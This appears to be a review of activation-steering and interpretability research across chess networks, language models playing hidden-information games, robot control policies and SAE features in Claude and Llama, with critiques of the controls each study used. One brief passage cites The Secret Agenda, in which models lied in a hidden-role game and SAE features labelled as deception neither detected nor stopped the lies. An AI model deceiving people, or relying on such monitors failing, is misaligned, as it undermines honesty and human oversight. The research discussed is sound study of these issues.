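Information can also go unused in a network trained to play well. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the older Leela network's final output step to each layer and found many puzzles where a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The measurements of look-ahead were much the same on these puzzles as on solved ones. The lost solutions were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves.

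Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers bias the network toward safety. They computed the direction in activation space that most increases the network's attention to the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a clearly larger gain than with random directions. However, the network failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before the change.

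The push was large, about half the length of a typical activation vector. Besides recovering solutions the network had already found, it led the network to solve 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggression, so a network that gives less weight to threats will do better on them whether or not it had already found the solution. The evidence that a late preference for safety overrides good moves is fairly strong, but the 71.7% figure combines that effect with a general shift toward attacking play.

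## Language models that play games

Maia-2 can blunder even when its activations contain enough information to find the right move. Similarly, researchers can read a fact about the game from a general-purpose language model's activations, often very accurately, but pushing the activations along the direction used to read that fact has little effect on the model's moves.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one because the model may not use the feature, or the researchers may have chosen a poor direction, the wrong layer or an unsuitable strength. Three studies from 2026 provide different evidence about which explanation is right.

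### Beliefs about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games with hidden information:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The hidden fact is how often the opponent plays A.
- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden facts are the opponents' cards.
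- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue about a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in. The hidden facts are the word and who the chameleon is.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names its action. They call a probe's estimate an internal belief. In four of five tests, these estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly.

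A small example shows why such a belief should matter. Suppose playing A earns 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B always earns 5. If the opponent plays A with probability p, then A is worth

8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p

which is more than 5 when p is above 0.5. A model that represents p as 0.7 should play A. If steering lowers that to 0.2, the model should switch to B, even though the moves listed in the prompt haven't changed.

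Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding the probe's weights, multiplied by 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20, to the activations. They chose the multiplier using 50 separate trials. They steered towards a different opponent strategy in the matrix games, a higher card for the opponent in poker, and a different secret word in The Chameleon.

They then compared the steered model's action probabilities with its probabilities in a game where the new belief was true. This standard is fair because it is based on the model's own play in that situation rather than ideal play. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With two actions, this is the absolute difference in the probability of A.

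In the matrix games, steering brought the probabilities closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, and for the models in The Chameleon, the result was around chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that there is a causal path from the belief to the action, but that the models make little use of it.

The 70% measures how often the probabilities moved the right way, not how far. The study also reports no random-direction control, and a random vector might score above 50% because the models tend to favour the letter A, whichever action it labels. If a model gives A a probability of 95% and the target is 60%, any disturbance that weakens this bias counts as a success. The causal path could therefore be even weaker than the 70% suggests.

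### Points left on the table

A test without steering gives stronger evidence that the models leave information unused. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy, then compared its expected points with those of the model's own play. The probe-based action did better in about 95% of matrix games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play.

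The 95% is less dramatic than it sounds, because even a model that gives the best action a probability of 99% loses a fraction of a point. The conclusion still held when the researchers scored only the model's most probable action, and the loss was large, as the 34.4% shows.

It is less clear that the models had formed a belief about the opponent's strategy. A linear predictor that saw only the raw game record did nearly as well as the probe, so the activations may hold a record of past moves from which the probe itself estimates the frequency of A. The same predictor did no better than chance on two harder facts, the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of the computation for those. But the steering test in matrix games used the opponent's strategy, for which the evidence of a computed belief is weakest.

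The models can also play well when probes have difficulty decoding the relevant belief. In one version of the matrix game, the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to infer the type from two payoff tables. Probes were least accurate at decoding the type in this version, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may choose an action directly from the game record and payoffs. If they do this in the ordinary games too, changing the belief would have little effect.

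Stating the probe's estimate in the prompt changed the models' actions much more than the internal belief did, but it didn't consistently earn more points. The gap between belief and best move was smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers could test only through its written answers. Acting on its own stated belief would have improved its payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

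### The doubtful Chameleon vector

The chance-level result in The Chameleon is weak evidence about how models use beliefs, because Sobotka and colleagues did not steer with a trained probe direction. They scored each candidate word by how closely the activations aligned with the model's embedding of that word, which is the vector the model uses to represent it, and then steered with the same embeddings.

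This method was already poor at reading the secret word. It was the one case where asking the model directly worked better than reading its activations. The researchers say that how they constructed the vector probably explains why steering failed. Another problem may be that pushing towards the embedding of "factory" makes the model more likely to write "factory" without making it treat "factory" as the secret word and choose a suitable clue.

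### Whose turn is it?

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) studied a much simpler game, Tic-Tac-Toe. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model writes its move as a number, from 1 to 9 for X and from 10 to 18 for O, so the centre square is 5 for X and 14 for O. Changing whose turn the model represents should therefore move its answer from one range to the other.

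Probes on the middle layer identified whose turn it was perfectly, even before the model was trained on the game. To steer the model, Nagar and Tan took the difference between its average activations on boards where X moves next and on boards where O does, and added multiples of that difference at each of six layers. The model's answer never moved from one player's range to the other's, at any layer or strength. Random vectors of equal length did disrupt the output when they were very large.

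The real direction had less effect than the random ones, but the control rules out one explanation, that the edits were too small to affect the output.

The model must still use whose turn it is, since it could hardly have played 154 full games without an illegal or unreadable move otherwise. The failed steering is therefore evidence only about this direction at these layers. It probably failed because the information is redundant. The prompt names the player to move, and the number of pieces also shows whose turn it is, since X always starts. Later layers can read either one again after the edit.

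Nagar and Tan also ran a patching experiment, which had a large effect. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece, which changed the best move. They then patched the activations at the answer position from a run on one board into a run on the other.

| Patch at the answer position | Plays the other board's best move |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 100 |
| Layer 25 of 28, paired board | 66 of 100 |
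| Layer 25 of 28, unrelated board | 12 of 100 |

The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged. The information that determines the move therefore seems to reach the answer position between layers 21 and 25. The model may still compute the move earlier at other positions, with attention copying the result to the answer position late in the network.

The figure of 12 for unrelated boards is a little puzzling. Nagar and Tan describe it as the number of times the model played the unrelated board's move. If the state at layer 25 already held a finished decision, a state from an unrelated board should transfer its move about as well as one from a paired board. Either the late state still depends on the rest of the prompt, or the figure is a count of something else, such as how often the model played the paired board's move.

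Patching and steering also tested different things here. The patch replaced everything at the answer position, but both boards in a pair had the same player to move, so it gave no information about the turn feature. Patching between boards with different players to move, or steering the turn direction at layer 25, would be a better comparison.

### A margin set in advance

The third study uses the stricter controls that the work on beliefs lacks, although its game players are not language models. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained small networks with two hidden layers of 128 units to play a bargaining game. They then trained SAEs with 192 dictionary directions on the activations just before the output. A single matrix turns these activations into a score for each action.

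One bargaining test combined a group of dictionary directions into a single edit. This edit was almost the same as raising the target action's score directly, since the part pointing in any other direction was at most 7.47% of the edit's length. Such an edit makes the action more likely almost by definition, so its success provides little evidence about the features.

A stricter test used features that were naturally active in the current position, so the edit could change with the situation. For comparison, Xiao and Wilson calculated the best possible edit for each position, which they call the oracle. They scored the learned features by

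(learned gain − gain of the strongest control) / oracle gain

and decided in advance that this had to reach 5%. The best learned intervention reached 2.44%, so they did not go on to test it on the networks they had held back.

The edits missed this margin but could still have changed play. The best fixed direction, the same in every position, achieved nearly half of the oracle's improvement, and the learned features added little beyond what simpler edits could do. If the learned features had been compared only with no edit, they might well have looked successful.

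In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, the learned directions raised the average bid on the high prizes by 0.03 to 0.06, less than the 0.05 to 0.10 achieved by the best of eight random dictionaries. The learned features did pass the paper's closest test on a language model, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B was used to name the emotion in a text. They beat the strongest control by 7.73% of the oracle's gain. The method can therefore find useful directions, but in these games it didn't find any that were clearly better than random ones.

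### Unused, or badly edited?

The payoff results are the best evidence that information can be present but unused, because they don't depend on finding the right edit. In these results, the unused information is the opponent's strategy in matrix games. In Tic-Tac-Toe, by contrast, the model clearly uses information about whose turn it is. The bargaining study provides little evidence about this explanation, because its edits act on directions that feed directly into the action scores.

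A poor direction could explain much of the weak steering in the belief study, and almost certainly contributed to it in The Chameleon. Probe weights also steered poorly in the taxi network. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing features aligned only with their truth probe mainly changed the probe's output. Feature labels can also mislead. In the hidden-role game of *The Secret Agenda* (2025), SAE features labelled as deception were seldom active when models lied, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lies.

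Sobotka and colleagues argue that a partial direction is not really a rival explanation. If the model's action depends on a richer representation that leaves out some of the accurate information, the model is still failing to use what it has. That is a reasonable account of bad play, but the difference matters for a test of a single feature, because a better direction might change the action reliably. Finding a direction that matters isn't always enough to correct a model's errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found that erasing the readable information lowered performance by 3.6 points, but steering along a fixed direction did not correct the errors.

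The choice of layer is another weakness of the belief study. Sobotka and colleagues steered at the layer they found when searching for a good probe, which was layer 10 for Llama and Qwen3 in the matrix games. In a related task, Llama's upcoming action became easier to predict mainly around layers 35 to 40. After an edit at layer 10, the model still has many layers in which it can reread the game record. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steered the language a model writes in, found that the best layers varied with the model, its size and the pair of languages. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the same patch failed at layer 21 and worked at layer 25. For bargaining, the choice of layer is unlikely to be the problem, because no later layers could undo the edit.

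The strength of the edits is hardest to judge in the belief study. A probe's weights have no natural length, so a multiplier of 20 could produce a large edit or a small one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a more useful measure, comparing each edit with the typical length of the activations. A direction from which a true-or-false fact could be read perfectly had no consistent effect at up to 8.6% of that length. The Tic-Tac-Toe edits were large enough to matter, judging by the random directions. In the bargaining study, simple controls changed the play, so weak edits are not an obvious explanation.

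A positive control, a direction already known to change the model's action, can help narrow down these explanations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) did not include one. Its probe predicted how firmly a model was committed to an action, with a rank correlation of 0.771, but steering towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

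Steering a single direction can change a language model's actions in other settings. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered a direction for whether a model would use an external tool, taken from before the model began its written reasoning. This changed some of the decisions, while steering a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. Sobotka and colleagues could run a similar check with a direction for the letter A. If steering that direction at layer 10 changed the chosen action and steering the belief direction did not, the layer would be a less likely explanation for the weak steering.

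## Robot control policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". It usually starts as a language model that also takes images as input, and is then trained on recorded robot movements to output actions. At each step it receives the latest image and outputs a small movement of the arm and a command for the gripper. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy runs again.

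Most of the experiments use one of two policies, OpenVLA or π0.5. OpenVLA represents each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a vision-language backbone to process the images and the instruction. A smaller network called the action expert then uses the backbone's results to produce several movements at once by refining random noise in steps.

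In a closed-loop test, the robot keeps acting after the edit, so every action changes the next input. Suppose an edit adds a 1% risk of an unrecoverable mistake at each step. The edit would look harmless on a single prediction, but over 200 steps the robot would finish the task only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The loop can also hide a real effect, because the policy may correct the arm's course after the edit disturbs it.

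In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of small errors adding up. When they replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with an SAE reconstruction that explained 99.9% of the variance, task success fell from 68.0% to zero. In failed runs of this kind, the robot typically stopped moving, so the camera image stopped changing and nothing prompted the arm to move again. They therefore add the reconstruction error back when they edit features.

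### One feature, one direction of movement

The arm's direction of movement is the simplest thing to measure in a closed loop. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) labels SAE features with concepts from a fixed list, such as "the arm goes down next". It keeps a label only if the label was right at least 90% of the time the feature was active, including on runs not used to choose the label.

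They then held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the predicted direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features clamped to the same multiple, and random directions of equal length, raised that share by no more than 8 percentage points. This is strong evidence that a single feature can move the arm as its label predicts, but weaker evidence about normal operation, because the clamped value exceeds any natural one and moving the arm a certain way is much easier than completing a task.

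In π0.5, the same kind of edit moved the arm along the predicted axis but in the wrong direction. Clamping the feature for movement along +x cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Directions from supervised probes also pointed the wrong way, so the labels were not the cause. This may be because the action expert's activations partly copy the draft movement it is refining. If a feature represents how far the draft already goes along +x, raising it could make the network correct the movement toward −x.

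In a driving planner, a feature's response to the road scene was also only a weak guide to its effect on braking. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, edited road images by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how each SAE feature changed. If a feature rises when a stop sign appears, raising it directly should make the planner brake harder. The direction of the effect matched this prediction in 61% of cases, and the correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in braking. The test was open-loop, meaning it measured planned paths without a car driving them.

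### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues measured whole tasks, using LIBERO, a collection of simulated jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. They chose which SAE features to test by looking at when each one changes:

1. Reduce the arm's path to the fewest points that straight lines can join while staying close to the real path. These points often mark events such as a grasp or a release.
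2. Group similar events from different runs of a task, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of the runs.
3. Compare each feature's activation around these events with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down.

The comparison first subtracts the feature's average, so a constant feature scores zero. For example, in a three-step window, activations of 0, 3, 3 score about 2.4 against the step up, while activations of 3, 3, 3 score 0 despite their higher average.

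They set each top-ranked feature to zero throughout a run, one feature per run. For comparison, they did the same with the features that had the highest average activation and with random features that were active at least once. The table gives task success in per cent, with ranges over the four layers tested in each part of π0.5.

| Where the feature was | No edit | Event-ranked | Most active | Random |
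|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4 | 0.0–15.2 | 0.0–0.2 | 73.0–95.7 |

In OpenVLA, the top three of the five event-ranked features account for nearly all of the fall. As in the Maia-2 experiment, the random features are a weak control because many of them may rarely be active. The most active features are a better control. Removing them should usually make a larger edit than removing the event-ranked features, but it caused a fall of only 4.5 points, compared with 19.2. A feature's timing was therefore a better guide to its importance than how active it was.

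However, the features do not seem specific to one task. Jin and colleagues selected features from the events of one task, and removing them lowered success by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 points on another. These features probably support movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

### Why π0.5's two parts react so differently

Distance from the action explains part of the difference. OpenVLA's layer 31 comes just before the output, so no later layers can repair an edit there, and π0.5's action expert produces the movement itself. The backbone affects the movement only through the results that the action expert looks up, and an edit at one backbone layer can change only the results from later layers. Jin and colleagues tested this by removing 16 random active features from the backbone at once. On one group of tasks, success fell from a baseline of 97.8% to 8.0%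 when they removed the features at layer 0 and to 79.3% at layer 5, but it stayed within about a percentage point of the baseline at layers 11 and 16.

Redundancy in the backbone could also explain why removing one feature hardly mattered, while removing 16 early ones often did. But removing 16 features is a much bigger disturbance, and the experiment has no control of equal size to separate these explanations.

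The format of the actions does not fully explain the differences in robustness. A small change can switch an OpenVLA token to another value, whereas π0.5's continuous movements can absorb small errors, which could help explain why its backbone is robust. But π0.5's action expert uses the same continuous format and is the most fragile of the three.

The collapse of the action expert is probably weak evidence about individual features. Its SAE has 1,024 entries for 1,024 dimensions, which leaves little room to separate overlapping features. OpenVLA's dictionary has eight times as many entries as dimensions. Some of the most active entries in the action expert's SAE may also carry an offset that the network always needs. Ahmed and colleagues found that in a version of π0.5 for a real robot, an offset shared by all activation vectors made up 88–95% of their length.

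A comparison of equal-sized edits supports this caution. Reducing the top event-ranked feature by 40% at layer 17 of the action expert lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 77.0%. Editing a random direction by the same amount lowered it to 89.0%, and editing a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, lowered it to 79.5%. The random edit therefore caused nearly half as large a drop as the feature edit. In OpenVLA, the 40% reduction had no measurable effect, and the study reports no equal-size control for removing a feature completely.

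### Turning a feature up or down

A graded edit multiplies a feature's activation by a number α, which removes the feature at α = 0, leaves it unchanged at α = 1 and doubles it at α = 2. In the action expert, task success rose from near zero to its baseline as α went from 0 to 1, with most of the rise in a narrow range of α. Success rates make the edit's effect look abrupt, even if the robot's movements change more gradually.

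Jin and colleagues therefore also measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. At α = 1.5, one feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm in one task, and a second feature raised it by 7.2 cm in another. The robot completed every trial. One of these two features came from the random sample, so the event ranking was not needed to find it. In a follow-up with 30 new starting positions, another feature raised the lift by 0.9 cm at α = 1.5 and 0.6 cm at α = 2.

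Amplifying that feature under an unrelated instruction did not raise the bowl higher. The feature seems to adjust a lift that the policy is already making, and there is no evidence that it can start one.

### Choosing when to steer

Removing a feature for a whole run can do far more damage than removing it briefly. Jin and colleagues removed one feature from the action expert at layer 17, in runs that began from positions where the unedited policy succeeds. The success rate was 16.7% when they removed it for the whole run, 71.1% when they removed it for the last 30 steps, and 58.3% when they removed it for an earlier stretch of 30 steps. They chose the earlier stretch because the feature was most active there, so that edit was larger as well as earlier.

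Steering at a constant strength can be harmful, because the arm may need a push at one moment and none a second later. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered ten movement-related neurons in OpenVLA, which succeeded 71.4% of the time without steering. Strong constant steering cut the success rate to as low as 1.8%. When they adjusted the strength at every step according to the remaining error, such as the gap between the arm's height and the desired height, the success rate stayed close to the unsteered level.

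Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerAct*, applied a similar idea to a single SAE feature. Their method starts with 24 runs of a task, each labelled as a success or a failure. It describes a feature's activation over time by the order of values in groups of three, so 2, 5, 3 and 20, 50, 30 both count as "lowest, highest, middle". There are six possible orders, and their frequencies, with a few other statistics, summarise a run. The method then picks the feature with the largest value of

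2D(success, failure) − D(success, success) − D(failure, failure)

where D is the average distance between the summaries of two runs. The chosen feature therefore behaves differently in good and bad runs and consistently within each group.

During a new run, the method steers only if there is enough history to compare with the earlier runs and that history looks more like the failures than the successes. It then tries strengths from −10 to 10 and uses the one predicted to bring the feature's pattern closest to its pattern in the successful runs. The prediction covers only the feature's activation, not what the robot will do.

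Zhou and colleagues tested this on two robot action models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, and it improved results in 34 of the 36 combinations of simulated task and model. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

| Tasks | Model | No steering | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, simulated grippers | π0.5 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, simulated grippers | Fast-WAM | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| DexJoCo, simulated hands | π0.5 | 62.3 | 71.9 |
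| DexJoCo, simulated hands | Fast-WAM | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| Three tasks on a real robot | π0.5 | 31.1 | 52.2 |

Adjusting the strength contributed little. With the two conditions still in place, constant strengths of 1 and 2 gave 75.8% and 75.7% on RoboTwin with π0.5, compared with 77.7% for the full method. With 1,800 runs per setting, the standard error of each difference is about 1.4 points, so chance could explain the gap.

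The conditions for steering mattered much more, at least on VLABench, another set of simulated tasks:

| When π0.5 could be steered | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 23.6% |
| At any time | 22.4% |
| After 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| After 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| When the run looked like a failure | 23.1% |
| When there was enough history | 29.9% |
| When both conditions held | 36.1% |

Steering at any time gave no benefit. This may be partly because the method in that case chooses its strengths from very short histories, so the test does not isolate timing completely. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate the stage of the movement from the robot's state at that moment. The tests of strength and timing used different tasks, and none combined a constant strength with steering at any time.

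A person can also choose when to steer. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), an operator waited until a navigating robot had taken a wrong turn or got stuck in a loop, then added a vector that makes the policy write out its reasoning. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. However, the operator steered only after the unsteered policy had failed, so steering could hardly have lowered the score. A fairer baseline would give the unsteered policy a second chance too.

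Zhou and colleagues also report no test of SteerAct that steers a random feature or direction under the same two conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the feature they chose. That feature could also be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show how this can happen with a simple network that can take an upper or a lower route to a goal. The network's activations at the fork are identical whichever route it then takes, so activations from the two kinds of run differ only after the choice. Steering with the average difference between those activations gave the upper route a probability of 41%, compared with 43% without steering, while a vector computed from the gradients of the chosen actions raised it to 82%. A symptom could still help SteerAct detect when a run is going wrong, even if steering it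 had little effect.

SteerAct worked better in π0.5's backbone than in its action expert, with success rates of 77.7% against 70.9% on RoboTwin and 52.2% against 33.3% on the real robot. These results are compatible with the ablations, in which removing one backbone feature had almost no effect, because redundancy can hide the loss of a feature without preventing an added push from working. The unedited policy also had less room to improve on LIBERO, where it succeeded on about 97% of runs, than on RoboTwin, where it failed on almost a third.

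## Steering one feature in a language model

When researchers clamp a feature in a robot, they can check whether the arm moved as predicted. The effect is harder to predict in a language model, which can write almost anything. Researchers usually expect that raising a feature for a topic or operation will make the model write about that topic or carry out that operation.

### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

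The idea that steering one feature works in a large commercial model comes mainly from Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They clamped each feature to a multiple m of f_max, the highest activation it had reached on their text samples. On a prompt unrelated to the feature, its activation is zero, so the edit adds m·f_max times the feature's decoder direction.

One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, and it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

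Another feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. When the researchers asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model's normal answer was to walk. With the transit feature set to 5 times its maximum activation, the answer was to walk across the bridge.

The third example tests a more precise prediction. This feature is active on the names of program functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers clamped it to 5 times its maximum while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. If the feature only promoted words related to addition, the model would be unlikely to give the correct sum as well.

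All three edits are far outside the natural range of 0 to f_max. The study's mildest successful edit that raised a feature used twice the maximum. When a user tells the model to forget a word, it normally replies that it has, which is impossible because the word is still in its input. A feature for internal conflict was already active just before this reply. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made the model repeat the word and output an explanation that it cannot forget.

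Templeton and colleagues present these results as examples and give no success rates over a set of prompts. They say they did not rigorously compare their features with other steering methods. They had no good way to measure how reliably a feature activates on all the text that fits its description, and they read only one layer, in the middle of the model. The examples show that single features can have specific effects, but not how common such features are.

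### The same method on Llama 3.1

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on Claude, so Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features that another language model had labeled. Unlike in the Claude study, 0 on their steering scale means no change, and the numbers are not multiples of the maximum.

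These tests confirmed the basic result. A layer-18 feature for coffee was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as test sentences became more closely related to coffee. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered and with coffee when the feature was steered at strength 2. At strength −2, a sentence that would have ended in "100% Arabica coffee" ended in "100% natural" instead. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one for sadness at strength 10 and one for hypothetical statements at strength 15.

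Ronge and colleagues report that steering worked best in middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and did little in late layers. They describe this as an impression from their examples, not a measurement.

Strength had some odd effects. The model's normal favourite sport was baseball. With a tennis feature at strength 1 it switched to soccer, and only at strength 2 did it choose tennis. Ronge and colleagues leave this unexplained, but it could happen even if steering works in a perfectly regular way. Suppose the model picks the word with the highest score, and the tennis feature raises the score of tennis a lot and that of soccer a little. With invented numbers:

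| Word | No steering | Added per unit | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Soccer | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Tennis | 2.0 | 3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Soccer becomes the most likely word at strength 1 because it started close behind baseball. So a surprising word at one strength doesn't prove that the feature is mislabeled.

Other labels were clearly wrong. A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down to −20 on a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on the word "exposure" in photography, and turning it down removed the word there as well. In both cases, the effect of steering matched what activates the feature.

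Some features depended on context. One feature, labelled as drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to "coffee" alone but did respond after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. The layer-18 coffee feature responded to the word "coffee" wherever it appeared.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their study doesn't measure what share of features fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern for anyone who wants to use steering for safety. That is fair, but testing a feature on varied text before steering it could catch many of these failures. The pigeon feature would be harder to catch this way. It was active on "Racing Pigeon", but steering it at strengths 2, 5 and 10 made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

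### One feature that starts step-by-step reasoning

Language models often solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for single SAE features that make a model do this when the prompt asks only for the answer. They chose the features in three steps:

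1. Give the model 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once with a request for a direct answer and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
2. Compare the average SAE activations at the first generated token, and keep the features that differ most between the two prompts.
3. Steer each remaining feature by itself and keep those that consistently improve the results.

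They fixed the layer, feature and strength for each model on separate validation questions. The edit changes the feature's value a before the encoder's nonlinear step:

a′ = a + α · average(|a|)

The addition comes before negative values are set to zero, so it can switch on an inactive feature. The edit was made only at the first generated token. The table gives accuracy on new GSM8K questions, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

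| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, one feature steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

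Steering one feature a single time recovered 71% to 102% of the gain from the step-by-step prompt. This worked on the Qwen models even though their prompts contained a marker that normally turns reasoning off. Steering the same features, which were chosen on mathematics, also raised accuracy on a logical-deduction task in five of the six models.

Steering brought no consistent gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. He et al. suggest that these questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. However, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy in all six models, in one case to 15.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In three models, those answers averaged 495–510 tokens with little variation, so a length limit probably cut many off before the final answer. A similar limit on GSM8K would have lowered the step-by-step scores of the two Qwen models,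 whose answers were the longest, and made steering look closer to prompting than it is.

The gains come with longer answers, so the feature seems to make the model write out work it could already do. It may do this just by changing the first word. If an answer starts with "To find" instead of a number, the unsteered model is likely to keep explaining. He and colleagues argue that the feature isn't purely stylistic. When they told a model to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Next" but without calculating, the feature was less active than under the direct prompt. Because that experiment concerns what activates the feature, it doesn't show how steering works. Forcing the same first word without steering would be a more direct comparison.

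### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The first-word problem also affects experiments on planning. A model could write a rhyming line by choosing the last word in advance and working towards it, or by improvising until it needs a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, does. Instead of an SAE, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total. It is similar to the transcoders used on Leela, but each feature can contribute to several later layers.

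Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote this line. The researchers traced the computation backwards from the final word to these features, which had received input from features for the sound of "grab it".

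Lindsey and colleagues then edited the features at the line break:

- Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.
- Suppressing both words and adding a "green" feature from another poem raised the probability of a different ending. The same edit had no effect at any other position they tried.
- Adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature to 25 randomly chosen poems made the line end in the added word 70% of the time.

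The new lines were usually sensible. After a first line ending in "light", the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line doesn't rhyme, so the added word overrode the rhyme the model would otherwise have used. One example for the rabbit feature ends in "hare", which suggests the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

The 70% figure measures how often the model uses a planned word that researchers supply, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

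### A stricter definition of planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test that works on any text. For a feature to count as planning for a later word, that word must first be among those its decoder direction promotes most. Second, subtracting the direction at an early position must change the next token, change at least one token between that position and the later word, and remove the later word from the output. A feature that promotes the word but matters only just before the model writes it counts as improvising. The test is inconclusive if the word is already in the prompt or the edit produces nonsense.

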